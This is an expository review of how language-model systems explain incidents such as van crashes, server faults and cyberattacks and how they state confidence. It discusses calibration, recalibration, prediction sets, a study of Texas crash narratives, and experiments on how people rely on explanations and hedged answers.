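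The problem of finding causes in records that mostly describe behaviour does carry over. A bank's log can show five transfers in an hour, but not why the customer made them. Describing them in a fraud narrative as an attempt to hide the origin of the money goes beyond the evidence in the same way as attributing a quiet day to stress.

Insurers and banks could also test whether overreach predicts error. Zhu and colleagues couldn't tell how often an overreaching explanation happened to be right, because the student datasets don't include the true causes. But investigators eventually establish the cause of some crashes and suspicious payments, and insurers and banks could audit the original reports on those cases.

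### Weighing rivals and settling too early

A report can stay within its evidence and still be poor if the software never generated the right cause as a candidate. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) tested eight language models on 27 datasets that require explanations from incomplete evidence. Two of the datasets, both about everyday situations, allow a direct comparison between choosing an explanation from a list and producing one. Average accuracy on the first was 84.5% for choosing and 38.2% for producing, and on the second it was 82.8% and 47.5%.

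Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model choosing from a short list can pick the right answer by chance, and a judge who compares a free-form answer with one reference explanation may reject a different but reasonable one. Still, software that is good at ranking the four causes of the van crash may be much worse at suggesting the deer as a cause without a list.

Salimi and colleagues also examined the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Reasoning that preceded correct answers scored higher for how thoroughly it compared the candidates (0.62 against 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1) and how much of the evidence it covered (0.72 against 0.61). Across all eight models, unresolved contradictions were more common in failed reasoning from the first steps. These results don't prove that comparing candidates improves answers, because hard cases could cause both worse comparisons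 and more errors. The written reasoning also may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The clearest evidence of early commitment comes from cases in which models had to name the group behind a cyberattack. In each run, a model received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and answered after each turn. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. The accuracy figures imply that 326 of the 400 first answers were wrong, and the models later corrected only seven of those.

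Sticking with an answer isn't always a mistake, since the early evidence may be the most informative. The test also encouraged consistency, because models had to name a single group at each turn, couldn't give a probability, and could see their earlier answers. The researchers ran each case once per model, with built-in reasoning switched off or, where that wasn't possible, set to a minimum. Changing answers often didn't ensure accuracy either, since the smallest model did so in 48% of its runs and was never right at the end. Repeating the cases with the evidence in reverse order would show how much the evidence seen first affects the final answer.

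In the van incident, the risk is that the software attributes the event to a medical episode after two unanswered calls and keeps that explanation when the driver-assistance log arrives. Asking for an update may not help much if the software starts from its earlier conclusion.

Letting models gather their own evidence didn't solve the problem. In tests where they could ask questions or run checks, the share of relevant steps fell as the investigation went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, though the longest investigations also tended to be the hardest. Results were weakest for faults in cloud systems, where the best model identified both the type of fault and the faulty component in 10% of cases, and four of the eight models never did. ARGUS did far better in its own test, but it used different tools and the faults were probably easier.

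### When a statement outweighs a sensor

Incident files often include both measurements and somebody's account of what happened. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, tested what language models do when the two conflict. They created 252 multiple-choice cases in which sensor data pointed to the correct answer and a user's statement pointed to a wrong one. For example, the motion data might indicate walking while the user claimed to be sitting at a desk.

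In 144 cases, the data consisted of raw motion statistics, such as a mean acceleration of 0.2801. All four models chose the user's answer at least 90% of the time and the answer the sensor data supported less than 2% of the time. The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 4 billion.

The models relied more on data that was easier to read. With smart-home logs that included room names, the largest model chose the sensors' answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 8–10% for the other three. With labelled health data, such as a resting heart rate of 95 beats per minute against a usual 65, two models chose the sensors' answer in more than half of the cases and the user's in no more than 15%. The other two mostly chose an answer that neither source supported.

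This looks more like an inability to read the numbers than misplaced trust in people. When Zhang and colleagues gave two of the models sensor data with no conflicting statement, they were right only 29–41% of the time overall, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. A model that can't interpret the measurements has little but the statement to rely on. An experimental adjustment to the same models' internal processing raised accuracy on the motion data from below 2% to between 22% and 28%, still about as good as guessing. Describing the readings in words raised one model's accuracy across all the cases from 4.0% to 15.5% and left the other's unchanged.

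The study used artificial data, fixed templates for the statements and no large models, so its exact rates may not carry over. The risk is particularly serious in insurance, where the person making the statement may benefit from the outcome. For example, a claimant may say that a van was stationary when a car hit it, while the motion record shows the van moving at 40 km/h. Software that pastes the raw record into a prompt may produce a report that repeats the claimant's version. It would be safer to calculate the speed with conventional software first and give the model a labelled result. The report should still mention the conflict, because the sensor may have been loose or faulty and the claimant may be right.

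### When someone else summarises the report

The person who makes the decision may never see the original report. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term *uncertainty absorption* for cases where someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The recipient can't check the inference, so she has to trust whoever made it. This gives that person influence over the decision, even without formal authority to make it.

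Some of this is unavoidable, and much of it is useful. A dispatcher has no time to study motion traces, and a specialist may interpret them better. But whoever writes the summary has to guess what later readers will need.

Suppose the fleet's night log condenses the four-cause report to "Van hit barrier at 02:10, probable medical episode, driver not answering." The insurer's file then shortens this to "Driver had medical episode, hit barrier." The first summary omits the 10% chance of a driver-assistance fault, and the second omits "probable". Each edit looks reasonable, but together they turn the four-cause report into the confident narrative. The audit summary in Project Nemo is handed over in a similar way.

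Language models can also remove signs of doubt when they condense text. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared hedging in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos before and after compression. The compressed transcripts tended to contain fewer conversational hedges, although the effect depended on how the researchers set up the input. Formal hedges increased in some versions, but not enough to offset the loss. In a version that used retrieval, where a system looks up relevant material before answering, conversational hedges and total hedges fell significantly, while formal hedges did not change significantly.

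Witnesses tend to express doubt conversationally. A summary can easily turn "I think he sort of slumped over" into "the driver slumped over", which sounds like a firm observation and makes a medical episode seem more likely. But "sort of" is often just a habit of speech, and cutting it may lose nothing. Counting hedges can't distinguish these cases, so a better test for incident reports would be to trace each claim through the summary and check whether it kept its qualification.

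Small losses add up when an explanation is summarized repeatedly. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping a particular caveat, the caveat has a 51% chance of remaining after three successive summaries (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Several summaries of the same evidence can also look like independent evidence. Suppose medical episodes cause 30% of night-time van crashes, and the braking record and unanswered calls raise the probability to 55%. This evidence shifts the odds from 30:70 to 55:45, a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. The insurer's software then finds a medical episode named in both the fleet's log and the dispatcher's note. If it treats the two as independent, it applies the ratio twice and arrives at 78%. The extra 23 points come from counting the same braking record and unanswered calls twice. The software could have detected the overlap if both summaries had listed that evidence.

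## How systems produce a confidence figure and whether it holds

The 55% chance of a medical episode in the van report is invented. In a real system, the meaning of such a figure depends partly on its source. It may be based on what a model wrote when asked for its confidence, how often the model's answers agree, how much evidence the software collected, or how often similar figures proved right in the past.

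### Five ways to get a figure

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to prompt the model to name a cause and state the probability that it is right. The model writes "55%" just as it writes the rest of the report. This works with any model, but nothing ensures that the number matches how often the model is right. A language model also computes a probability internally for each word it might write next, but Rafe and Das (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* that the probability of writing the word "yes" isn't the probability that the answer is yes. An early version of ARGUS, the tool for diagnosing server faults, asked its model for a confidence score, but Senja and colleagues dropped the score because it was poorly calibrated and changed between runs of the same scenario.

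Sampling estimates confidence from how much a model's answers vary. The software gives the model the same evidence 20 times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and reports the share in each group. If 14 of the 20 answers name a medical episode, the confidence in a medical episode is 70%. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, expresses the spread across groups as one number, which is zero when all the answers agree. But agreement shows only that the model is consistent, so a model that misread the braking record the same way every time would still score 100%.

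Another option is to have a second model score the diagnosis. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for failures in cloud services. The scorer is given the incident, the proposed cause and similar past incidents with their known causes. It first rates whether the past incidents provide enough evidence to judge the new one, and then rates the proposed cause. An optimization step combines the two ratings into one figure. *PACE-LM* reports well-calibrated results across several diagnostic models, but calibration alone doesn't show that the scores separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. GPT-4 found the right cause in 43.4% of the paper's incidents, so a score of 43% on every GPT-4 diagnosis would also have been calibrated.

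The current version of ARGUS computes a confidence label from the record of its investigation, using a fixed rule outside the model. The rule considers the share of queries to the live system that succeeded and how many kinds of background material (troubleshooting guides, similar past incidents and notes on the subsystem) went into the prompt. If every query succeeded and at least two kinds of material were available, the label is "Very High". If 60% or more succeeded, but not all, and at least one kind was available, it is "High". The scale runs down to "Very Low", for an investigation with no successful queries and no background material.

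The model can't inflate this label, but the rule ignores what the queries returned. All of them can succeed and still return evidence that fits two causes equally well. Applying the rule to the published query counts gives "Very High" for seven of the ten test diagnoses, including the two that received only partial marks for correctness, and "High" for the other three. Ten cases are too few to show that the label is misleading, but they give no sign that it tracks errors either. The label also doesn't reflect evidence that the software can't query, because a query it can't make never counts as a failure. One engineer described a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that a program's files couldn't be downloaded. It missed the reason, a clean-up policy that had deleted them, because it had no connection to the system that held the policy.

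The last method, recalibration, corrects an existing figure. Someone collects cases with known answers, compares the stated probabilities with how often they came true, and fits a formula that converts one into the other. The formula in *Platt scaling*, a standard version, uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

Changing a raises or lowers every probability, while changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. On the Texas crash data described below, Rafe and Das found a = −0.82 and b = 1.63. If the van software had the same errors, its 55% for a medical episode would become 38%, and its 10% for a driver-assistance fault would become about 1.2%. The dispatcher would still send an ambulance, but the fault would fall below the fleet manager's 3.2% threshold, so she would skip the inspection. The corrected figures for the four causes would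 total only about 50%, because the formula treats each cause as a separate yes-or-no question. The software would have to rescale them or assign the rest to unlisted causes.

The main alternative, isotonic regression, fits a series of rising steps instead of a smooth curve. Neither method can move a true case above a false one that the software ranked higher, so recalibration doesn't fix poor discrimination.

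### Abstaining, or answering with a list

Software that produces a confidence figure can decline to answer when the figure is below a cut-off, as the hospital sepsis tool did when it sent uncertain predictions for a further check. Raising the cut-off reduces the number of answers, but it lowers the error rate among them only if correct answers tend to get higher confidence figures than wrong ones.

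A *prediction set* is a list of candidate answers built to include the true one at a chosen rate. Suppose a fleet operator has closed 99 crash investigations and wants lists that include the true cause 90% of the time. For each closed crash, the software looks up the probability it had given to the true cause. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. If the 90th is 8%, the software lists every cause with a probability of at least 8% in each new report. The van's list would then contain a medical episode, sleep or distraction, and a driver-assistance fault, but not a staged event.

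The guarantee assumes that the new crash comes from the same pool as the 99 old ones. If so, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This is true even if the percentages are badly calibrated, but the lists will be longer.

Statisticians call the assumption *exchangeability*, which means the new case could swap places with any old one without changing the odds. The assumption fails if the fleet buys a different model of van or fully investigates only its serious crashes. The method also requires the true cause of all 99 crashes. If ten of them had causes that the software never considers, one of those ten would take the 90th place and no cut-off would work.

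Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average over all crashes. If driver-assistance faults cause one crash in twenty, the lists could leave out the fault in every one of those crashes and still contain the true cause in 90% of all crashes. Rafe and Das discuss guarantees of this kind but don't claim one for their own results, which they report as estimates with confidence intervals.

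### A test on Texas crash narratives

Police in Texas produce about 560,000 usable crash narratives a year. These short accounts often mention things that the coded fields of the crash form miss, such as a driver's seizure. Rafe and Das analysed them with Jev, a model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev takes a narrative and a set of questions with fixed answer options, and returns an answer and a probability for each question without writing any text. TypeSafe says the probabilities are trained against outcomes but has published no calibration figures.

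The researchers put 27 questions to Jev about each of 195,857 narratives, at a total cost of about $30. Sixteen of the questions asked whether the narrative stated a particular thing, such as a medical episode or a mechanical failure. Three people with graduate training in transport safety then labelled a sample of 400 narratives. For each narrative, they answered about six of the 16 questions: every one to which Jev had given a probability of at least 5%, plus three chosen at random from the rest. They couldn't see Jev's answers, the form's coded fields or each other's labels. After the researchers excluded unclear and disputed cases, 2,416 judgments remained. The sample deliberately included many narratives with middling probabilities, so the researchers weighted the results to represent the wider collection. The weighted judgments provide about as much information as 1,265 equally weighted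 ones.

A "flag" is a probability above 50%. The human coders confirmed 90.2% of Jev's flags (its precision), and Jev flagged 91.5% of the cases they found (its recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.908. The first four rows of the table roughly match the four causes in the van report. "Average gap" is the calibration error, the average difference between the stated probability and how often the answer was "yes". The last column gives the share of flags that a person must read to reach 90% precision.

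| The narrative states | Precision | Recall | Average gap before and after recalibration (points) | Flags to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver had a medical episode | 78% | 91% | 2.6 → 0.3 | 14% |
| The driver was asleep or drowsy | 93% | 100% | 1.6 → 0.1 | 0% |
| A mechanical failure contributed | 96% | 54% | 3.2 → 3.4 | 0% |
| Someone acted intentionally | 33% | 100% | 3.5 → too few cases | 68% |
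| A vehicle was travelling the wrong way | 42% | 68% | 4.6 → 1.0 | 72% |
| All 16 questions | 90.2% | 91.5% | 2.3 → 0.7 | 0.8% |

The right answer was "yes" only 2.7% of the time, so software that gave 0% to everything would have had an average gap of 2.7 points, only slightly worse than the 2.3 points reported here. Jev's average probability was 4.8%, so an agency adding up its probabilities to count crashes would have overcounted by about 80%. The fitted formula implies that probabilities above roughly 79% were too low and those below it were too high.

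Recalibration cut the average gap by a factor of 3.3, to 0.7 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.1. Rafe and Das fitted the formula on half of the narratives, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 50 times with different splits. Eleven questions had enough "yes" cases for their own formula, and all of them improved except the one on mechanical failure. The labelling took about 3.4 hours per coder, so an insurer or a fleet with written accident reports could run a similar check.

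### How much a person still has to read

People usually decide how much human review software needs by limiting its error rate over all the cases it answers. When an event is rare, software can meet that limit while missing every occurrence. If 1% of narratives mention a medical episode, software that always answers "no" is wrong only 1% of the time and meets a 5% limit without any human review. Rafe and Das found that, by this measure, none of the nine factors with a matching coded field needed human review.

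Their alternative, the *review budget*, counts only flagged records. An analyst ranks the flags by probability and accepts as many as possible from the top while keeping the accepted group at or above the target precision. Somebody reads the rest, and the review budget is their share of all flags. Suppose the software flags 100 narratives and the target is 90%. Of the top 80 flags, 74 are right, which is 92.5%. Of the next ten, five are right, so accepting all ten would lower the precision to 79 out of 90, or 87.8%. If no lower cut-off meets the target, the analyst accepts 80 flags and the review budget is 20%.

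The budget for all 16 questions together is only 0.8%, partly because 90.2% of the flags were right before anyone read them. The budgets for individual questions are more useful. Jev would flag about 5,900 narratives a year in Texas for medical episodes, and a person would have to read about 850 of them. An agency interested in wrong-way driving would have to read almost three quarters of its flags.

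The researchers chose the cut-off using half of the narratives and tested it on the other half, because testing it on the same narratives would have made the budget look too good. The overall cut-off had 90.6% precision on the test half, but the lower confidence limit was 84.4%.

Mechanical failures needed no review, yet Jev missed 46% of the narratives that mentioned one. A low review budget therefore doesn't mean that the software finds everything, and an engineer looking for a recurring brake defect would have to search the unflagged narratives too.

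### What the officer wrote and what happened

The coders labelled what each narrative stated, not what they thought had probably happened. Under the instructions, a medical episode counted even if the officer only suspected one. If the officer at the van crash wrote "driver possibly had a seizure", the correct label would be "yes", even if the hospital later ruled a seizure out. A perfectly calibrated 95% from Jev would therefore mean a 95% chance that the officer had described a known or suspected medical episode, but the chance that the driver had one could be much lower.

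The choice of reference greatly affects the results. For medical episodes, the review budget was 14% with the coders' labels as the reference and 100% with the form's coded field. Officers often mention something in the narrative but leave the matching field blank, which makes a correct flag look wrong. When Jev flagged something that the coded field didn't record, the coders found it in the narrative 59% of the time. Neither reference establishes the cause of a crash. The coders' labels are better for judging how well software identifies what a narrative reports, which matters to an agency searching its files. A claims handler who needs to know whether the driver had a seizure still needs medical evidence.

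### Two frontier models on the same narratives

Rafe and Das also gave the 400 narratives to two general-purpose 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked them to state probabilities. In the table, the slope is b from the recalibration formula. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a higher slope means the probabilities were not extreme enough. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better.

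| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average gap (points) | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 90.2% | 91.5% | 0.908 | 2.3 | 1.63 | 0.0045 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95.9% | 97.6% | 0.967 | 2.8 | 2.55 | 0.0025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 81.4% | 0.885 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.0056 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate and had the largest calibration error. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best calibrated but missed almost a fifth of the cases. Fable still had the best Brier score because that score also depends on discrimination. Someone who wants to add up probabilities or compare them with a threshold would do better with Sol's raw figures. Someone with a few hundred labelled cases might do better to recalibrate Fable, since recalibrating Sol wouldn't recover the cases it missed.

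Earlier research mostly found that models overstate their confidence when asked for a number. Rafe and Das cite a 2023 comparison by Xiong and colleagues as an example. Neither Sol nor Fable showed that pattern here, and Fable hedged too much. The paper treats Sol as calibrated in the text but reports in a note to the results that all three models failed the calibration test. Sol's measured gap of 0.3 points fits the text better.

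These results come from a reading task, and the scoring left out narratives that the coders found unclear. A model that is well calibrated about what a paragraph states can still be badly calibrated about why a van crashed. The comparison shows that an accurate model isn't necessarily well calibrated, so a company that switches models needs to check calibration again.

### Designs for computer failures and attacks

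Computer systems seem like a good place to test confidence figures, since engineers often find the cause of a failure. But of the systems built to explain such failures, only PACE-LM checked its confidence figure against the causes engineers found. The others tested the diagnosis or the wording.

*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the reader evidence and rival explanations instead of a probability. The system proposes several causes and splits each into claims that evidence could support or contradict. For the van, "medical episode" might include the claim that the driver lost consciousness before the impact, and the hard braking would count against that claim. Specialist software agents look for evidence and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. The system then ranks the causes by support minus contradiction, which Bi and colleagues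 say is not a calibrated probability. An investigation can end as "resolved", "provisionally resolved", "need more evidence" or "stalled". A stalled report still lists the leading cause, the remaining rivals and the next check to make.

JustDiag! was tested on 66 real incidents from a large data centre. Another language model, GPT-5.4, graded each diagnosis against an account written by the centre's engineers. JustDiag! scored 57.7 on average, against 51.0 for a simpler version without explicit claims and rival explanations, but its investigations took about 45% longer. Three of its investigations stalled, while none did in the simpler version. In one of these three incidents, the simpler version identified an overloaded disk as the cause, while JustDiag! favoured a flood of network connections and kept the disk as a possible cause.

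Bi and colleagues call this behaviour "calibrated non-closure", but three cases are too few to show that the system stalls mainly when its leading diagnosis is wrong. The benefit of considering rival causes is also uncertain. In a smaller test on ten incidents, removing the competition between causes slightly raised the diagnosis score, from 53.6 to 55.8. It lowered a separate score for the quality of the reasoning record, but that score rewards systems for showing alternatives. Listing rival causes may help an engineer challenge a diagnosis without making it more accurate.

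*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) describes a system for reducing unsupported claims in reports on cyberattacks. An existing detector estimates which stage an attack has reached, and a language model turns the detector's output into a report. The system then splits the report into separate claims, compares each with that output and rewrites the report if fewer than 80% of the claims match. In tests with emulated attacks, 92% of the claims had support, compared with 68% for the same language model without these controls. The higher score is partly a result of the design, since the system rewrites reports that score poorly on the same measure.

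DeepFaith also gives the language model the detector's confidence, so that the report uses cautious wording when that confidence is low. Without this step, the share of supported claims was 90% instead of 92%. That comparison only counts supported claims, so it doesn't show whether the cautious wording appeared in the right places. Phan and colleagues treated the detector's output as the truth, so a report that faithfully repeated the wrong attack stage would receive a perfect score. In their worked example, the detector gives the leading stage a probability of 78%. If that figure is calibrated, a report that names that stage without qualification will be wrong in about 22% of such cases. The researchers ran the attacks themselves, so they could have checked the reports against the real stages.

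Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, compared decisions about alerts with known answers, using a public collection of network traffic labelled as harmless or malicious. Alerts, unlike explanations, make no claim about cause. The study treated a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for action at a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir recalibrated the probabilities of two simple classifiers and applied this threshold. They report that the weighted total of errors fell by "orders of magnitude" compared with a simulated analyst who escalated only alerts with a raw probability of at least 70%.

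Most of that gain could come from lowering the threshold from 70% to 9%, because the comparison changed the threshold and the calibration together. The design also includes a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, because such alerts are considered uncertain. The rule has no effect, since the 9% threshold already escalates all of them. For this decision, the uncertain cases are those near 9%. The experiment shows that the threshold is useful, but it does not show that people would follow it, because no human analysts took part.

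### Rare events, new populations and unknown causes

Low probabilities matter when missing an event could do serious harm. The dispatcher's threshold is 2%, so the difference between 0.5% and 3% could decide whether she sends an ambulance. Jev gives probabilities in steps of one percentage point and never gave 0% in 2.4 million answers, so its average probability for any event is at least 1%. A calibrated system's average probability equals the base rate, so Jev's raw output can't be calibrated for an event with a base rate below 1%. If the base rate is 0.4%, Jev's average is at least 0.6 percentage points too high.

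Pregnancy is the extreme example. Jev flagged a mention of it in 0.12% of narratives, but the average probability it assigned was 1.18%, about ten times as high. About 80% of that average came from narratives assigned the minimum probability of 1%. Recalibration can lower a stated 1%, but working out by how much requires enough true cases. The 400 labelled Texas narratives contained only five intentional acts. If a fleet checks 300 crashes and finds no staged ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

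A figure that is calibrated for one group can also be wrong for another. The van's evidence raised the chance of a medical episode from a base rate of 30% to 55%. If a second fleet has younger drivers and medical episodes cause only 10% of its crashes, the same likelihood ratio of 2.9 gives a probability of about 24%. Software that still printed 55% would be giving more than double the correct figure, even though its likelihood ratio was right. An operator who knows the second fleet's base rate can make this correction, provided that the likelihood ratio is the same for that fleet. It might not be, because young drivers may be more likely to ignore a call.

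For the same reason, Rafe and Das warn other states to fit their own recalibration formula instead of copying the Texas one. Officers elsewhere may also describe the same events in different words. A new version of the model can change the results, so the researchers used one version throughout and recorded its number with every answer.

Unknown causes are the hardest problem in checking calibration, which requires comparing stated probabilities with what actually happened. Suppose software gives its leading cause a 70% probability in 1,000 reports, and investigators establish the true cause in 200 of them. If the software was right in 140 of the 200, it looks perfectly calibrated. But the other 800 could all be right or all be wrong, so the true rate for the 1,000 reports could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. The true rate is unlikely to be at either extreme, but it could still differ from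 70% if investigators concentrate on expensive crashes or cases with good video, because the 200 would then not be a random sample.

The software can also influence the outcomes used to judge it. An investigator who has read "medical episode, 55%" and finds no better evidence may record a medical episode as the cause, and the software's report then counts as correct. Planting faults, as in the ARGUS tests, avoids this problem but may make the test too easy. A fleet operator could instead investigate a random sample of ordinary crashes and withhold the software's report from investigators until they have reached a conclusion.

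Some of those crashes would still have no clear cause, and leaving them out would make the software look better than it is. Rafe and Das left out the 49 answers (about 2% of the total) that their coders found unclear or disagreed about. Counting all 49 as errors by Jev would raise the overall review budget from 0.8% to 6.9%.

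## Experiments on people who read explanations and stated uncertainty

A calibrated figure is useful only if people make better decisions with it than without it. Researchers test this by giving volunteers an AI's answer, varying what comes with it, and recording what the volunteers do, especially when the answer is wrong. *Overreliance* means following an AI's wrong answer. *Error recovery* is the share of wrong answers that a reader rejects and replaces with the right one.

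The volunteers in these experiments made predictions about strangers, solved puzzles, checked claims, or answered medical, legal and trivia questions. None of them read an incident report, so the results apply to the two van reports only by analogy.

### What an explanation adds to a bare prediction

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested 320 people on two tasks. The volunteers saw a short table of facts about a person and judged whether that person earned more than a set amount, or whether a student would pass a class. They also saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also read a paragraph arguing for it in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each volunteer made 20 decisions and learned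 after each one whether it was right.

None of the three styles made people significantly more accurate than the prediction alone did. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often. The increase with mild persuasion wasn't significant, and extreme persuasion had a smaller effect, perhaps because the volunteers didn't find it convincing.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that agreement with the AI's wrong predictions rose as much as agreement with its right ones, and sometimes more. The explanations made people more willing to agree without making them better at telling when to agree. Following a mostly correct AI more often should still improve accuracy, but the gain can be small. If both kinds of agreement rise by five percentage points and the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by only two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which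 could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

A smaller experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of the explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 students solve visual puzzles by picking the panel missing from a grid of shapes. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer after seeing each. Some explanations were paragraphs written by a language model, and others were heatmaps of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

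Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale barely moved after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Since the students were more confident but no more accurate after the explanation, an insurer shouldn't take its claims handlers' confidence in a report as evidence that the report is helping them.

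### Visual puzzles and legal arguments

Cohen and colleagues then compared the effects of explanations and probabilities. They split 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten puzzles. One group worked without AI, while the other four saw AI answers that were right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Of these four groups, one saw only the answer, one also saw a paragraph of explanation, one a heatmap, and one the AI's probability for each of the eight options. A second experiment gave 80 students, in four groups, logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the same mix of right and wrong AI answers.

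| Task and what came with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Legal reasoning: nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Legal reasoning: model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Legal reasoning: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
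| Legal reasoning: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

(The 57.0% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.)

On the puzzles, readers of explanations corrected 13 of the AI's 80 wrong answers, while readers of probabilities corrected 30. This difference is only tentative evidence that the type of support mattered. A test across all four groups with AI support gave a p-value of .055, just above the usual limit of .05. This means that differences this large would appear by chance about 5.5% of the time if the type of support had no effect. The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI systems and accompanied different sets of puzzles. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

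The students didn't fully use the information in the puzzle probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate a simple form of abstention would have been: keep the AI's answer if its top two probabilities are more than 10 points apart, and otherwise use the student's. This rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities. The result comes from reanalysing the same 20 students' answers, so it needs a fresh test.

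On legal reasoning, readers of the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group. They followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

### Whether readers could check the argument

The reversal may have happened because readers could check the legal explanations. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so a reader can compare each step of an argument with the text. Checking an explanation of a visual puzzle is harder because the reader has to turn sentences back into shapes and positions. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason, along with others such as a better model and better explanations in the legal experiment.

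The probabilities were also worse in the legal experiment. ChatGPT-5 produced them on request, nobody calibrated them, and they were often very high when the answer was wrong. The puzzle system, by contrast, often spread its probability over several options. Seeing 95% next to a wrong answer gives a reader no reason to doubt it, so we can learn little from the legal experiment about how well people use good probabilities.

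Checkability can't be the whole explanation either. The expert explanations were also in words and dealt with the same legal questions, yet their readers were right only 55.5% of the time. The instructions may matter more. The researchers asked the model to explain its best choice for the puzzles, but to comment on every answer option in one or two sentences for the legal questions. The most successful explanation in the study was therefore closer to a list of alternatives than to a confident narrative, and readers could see the model's objection to a particular option and disagree with it.

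The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle which reason matters most. A better test would use the same legal questions and model, and vary only whether the explanation covered one option or all.

Incident reports contain some claims that readers can check and some that they can't. A fleet engineer can check "the van braked hard at 02:10" against the motion record. No one can check "the driver suffered a medical episode", because the record has no cabin video or medical evidence. If explanations help by letting readers check claims, an explanation should improve the engineer's judgement of the first claim much more than her judgement of the second.

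### Hedges that begin with "I'm not sure"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The first group's answers contained no hedges. In the second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

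People who saw the AI's answers without hedges were right 63.9% of the time. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%, a statistically significant improvement. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, which was not significant. The group with no AI did best, at 74.2%. This isn't surprising, since the AI was wrong half the time and 93% of the people without it said they had searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw its unhedged answers.

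The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The first-person hedges still helped, apparently by making people more cautious about an AI that deserved caution.

The detailed results suggest that the two kinds of hedge worked differently. When the AI was wrong and its answer contained no hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. First-person hedges may have made readers warier of the whole system, and impersonal hedges only of the answers that contained them. These figures come from exploratory analyses with wide margins of error, so the pattern needs confirming.

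Readers also gave different answers when asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 said it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human.

### Length and fluency

An explanation's length can affect readers as well as its content. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability the researchers had extracted from inside the model. Most lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions alone, so they had to rely largely on the explanation.

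People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. An insurer that asks its software for fuller reports may therefore make its claims handlers more confident in the reports without making the reports more accurate.

The researchers also had the models write explanations in three lengths and three levels of confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates came closer to the truth. Participants also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which random hedges can't achieve. This is good evidence for varying the wording with the case, as long as the model's internal probability is informative.

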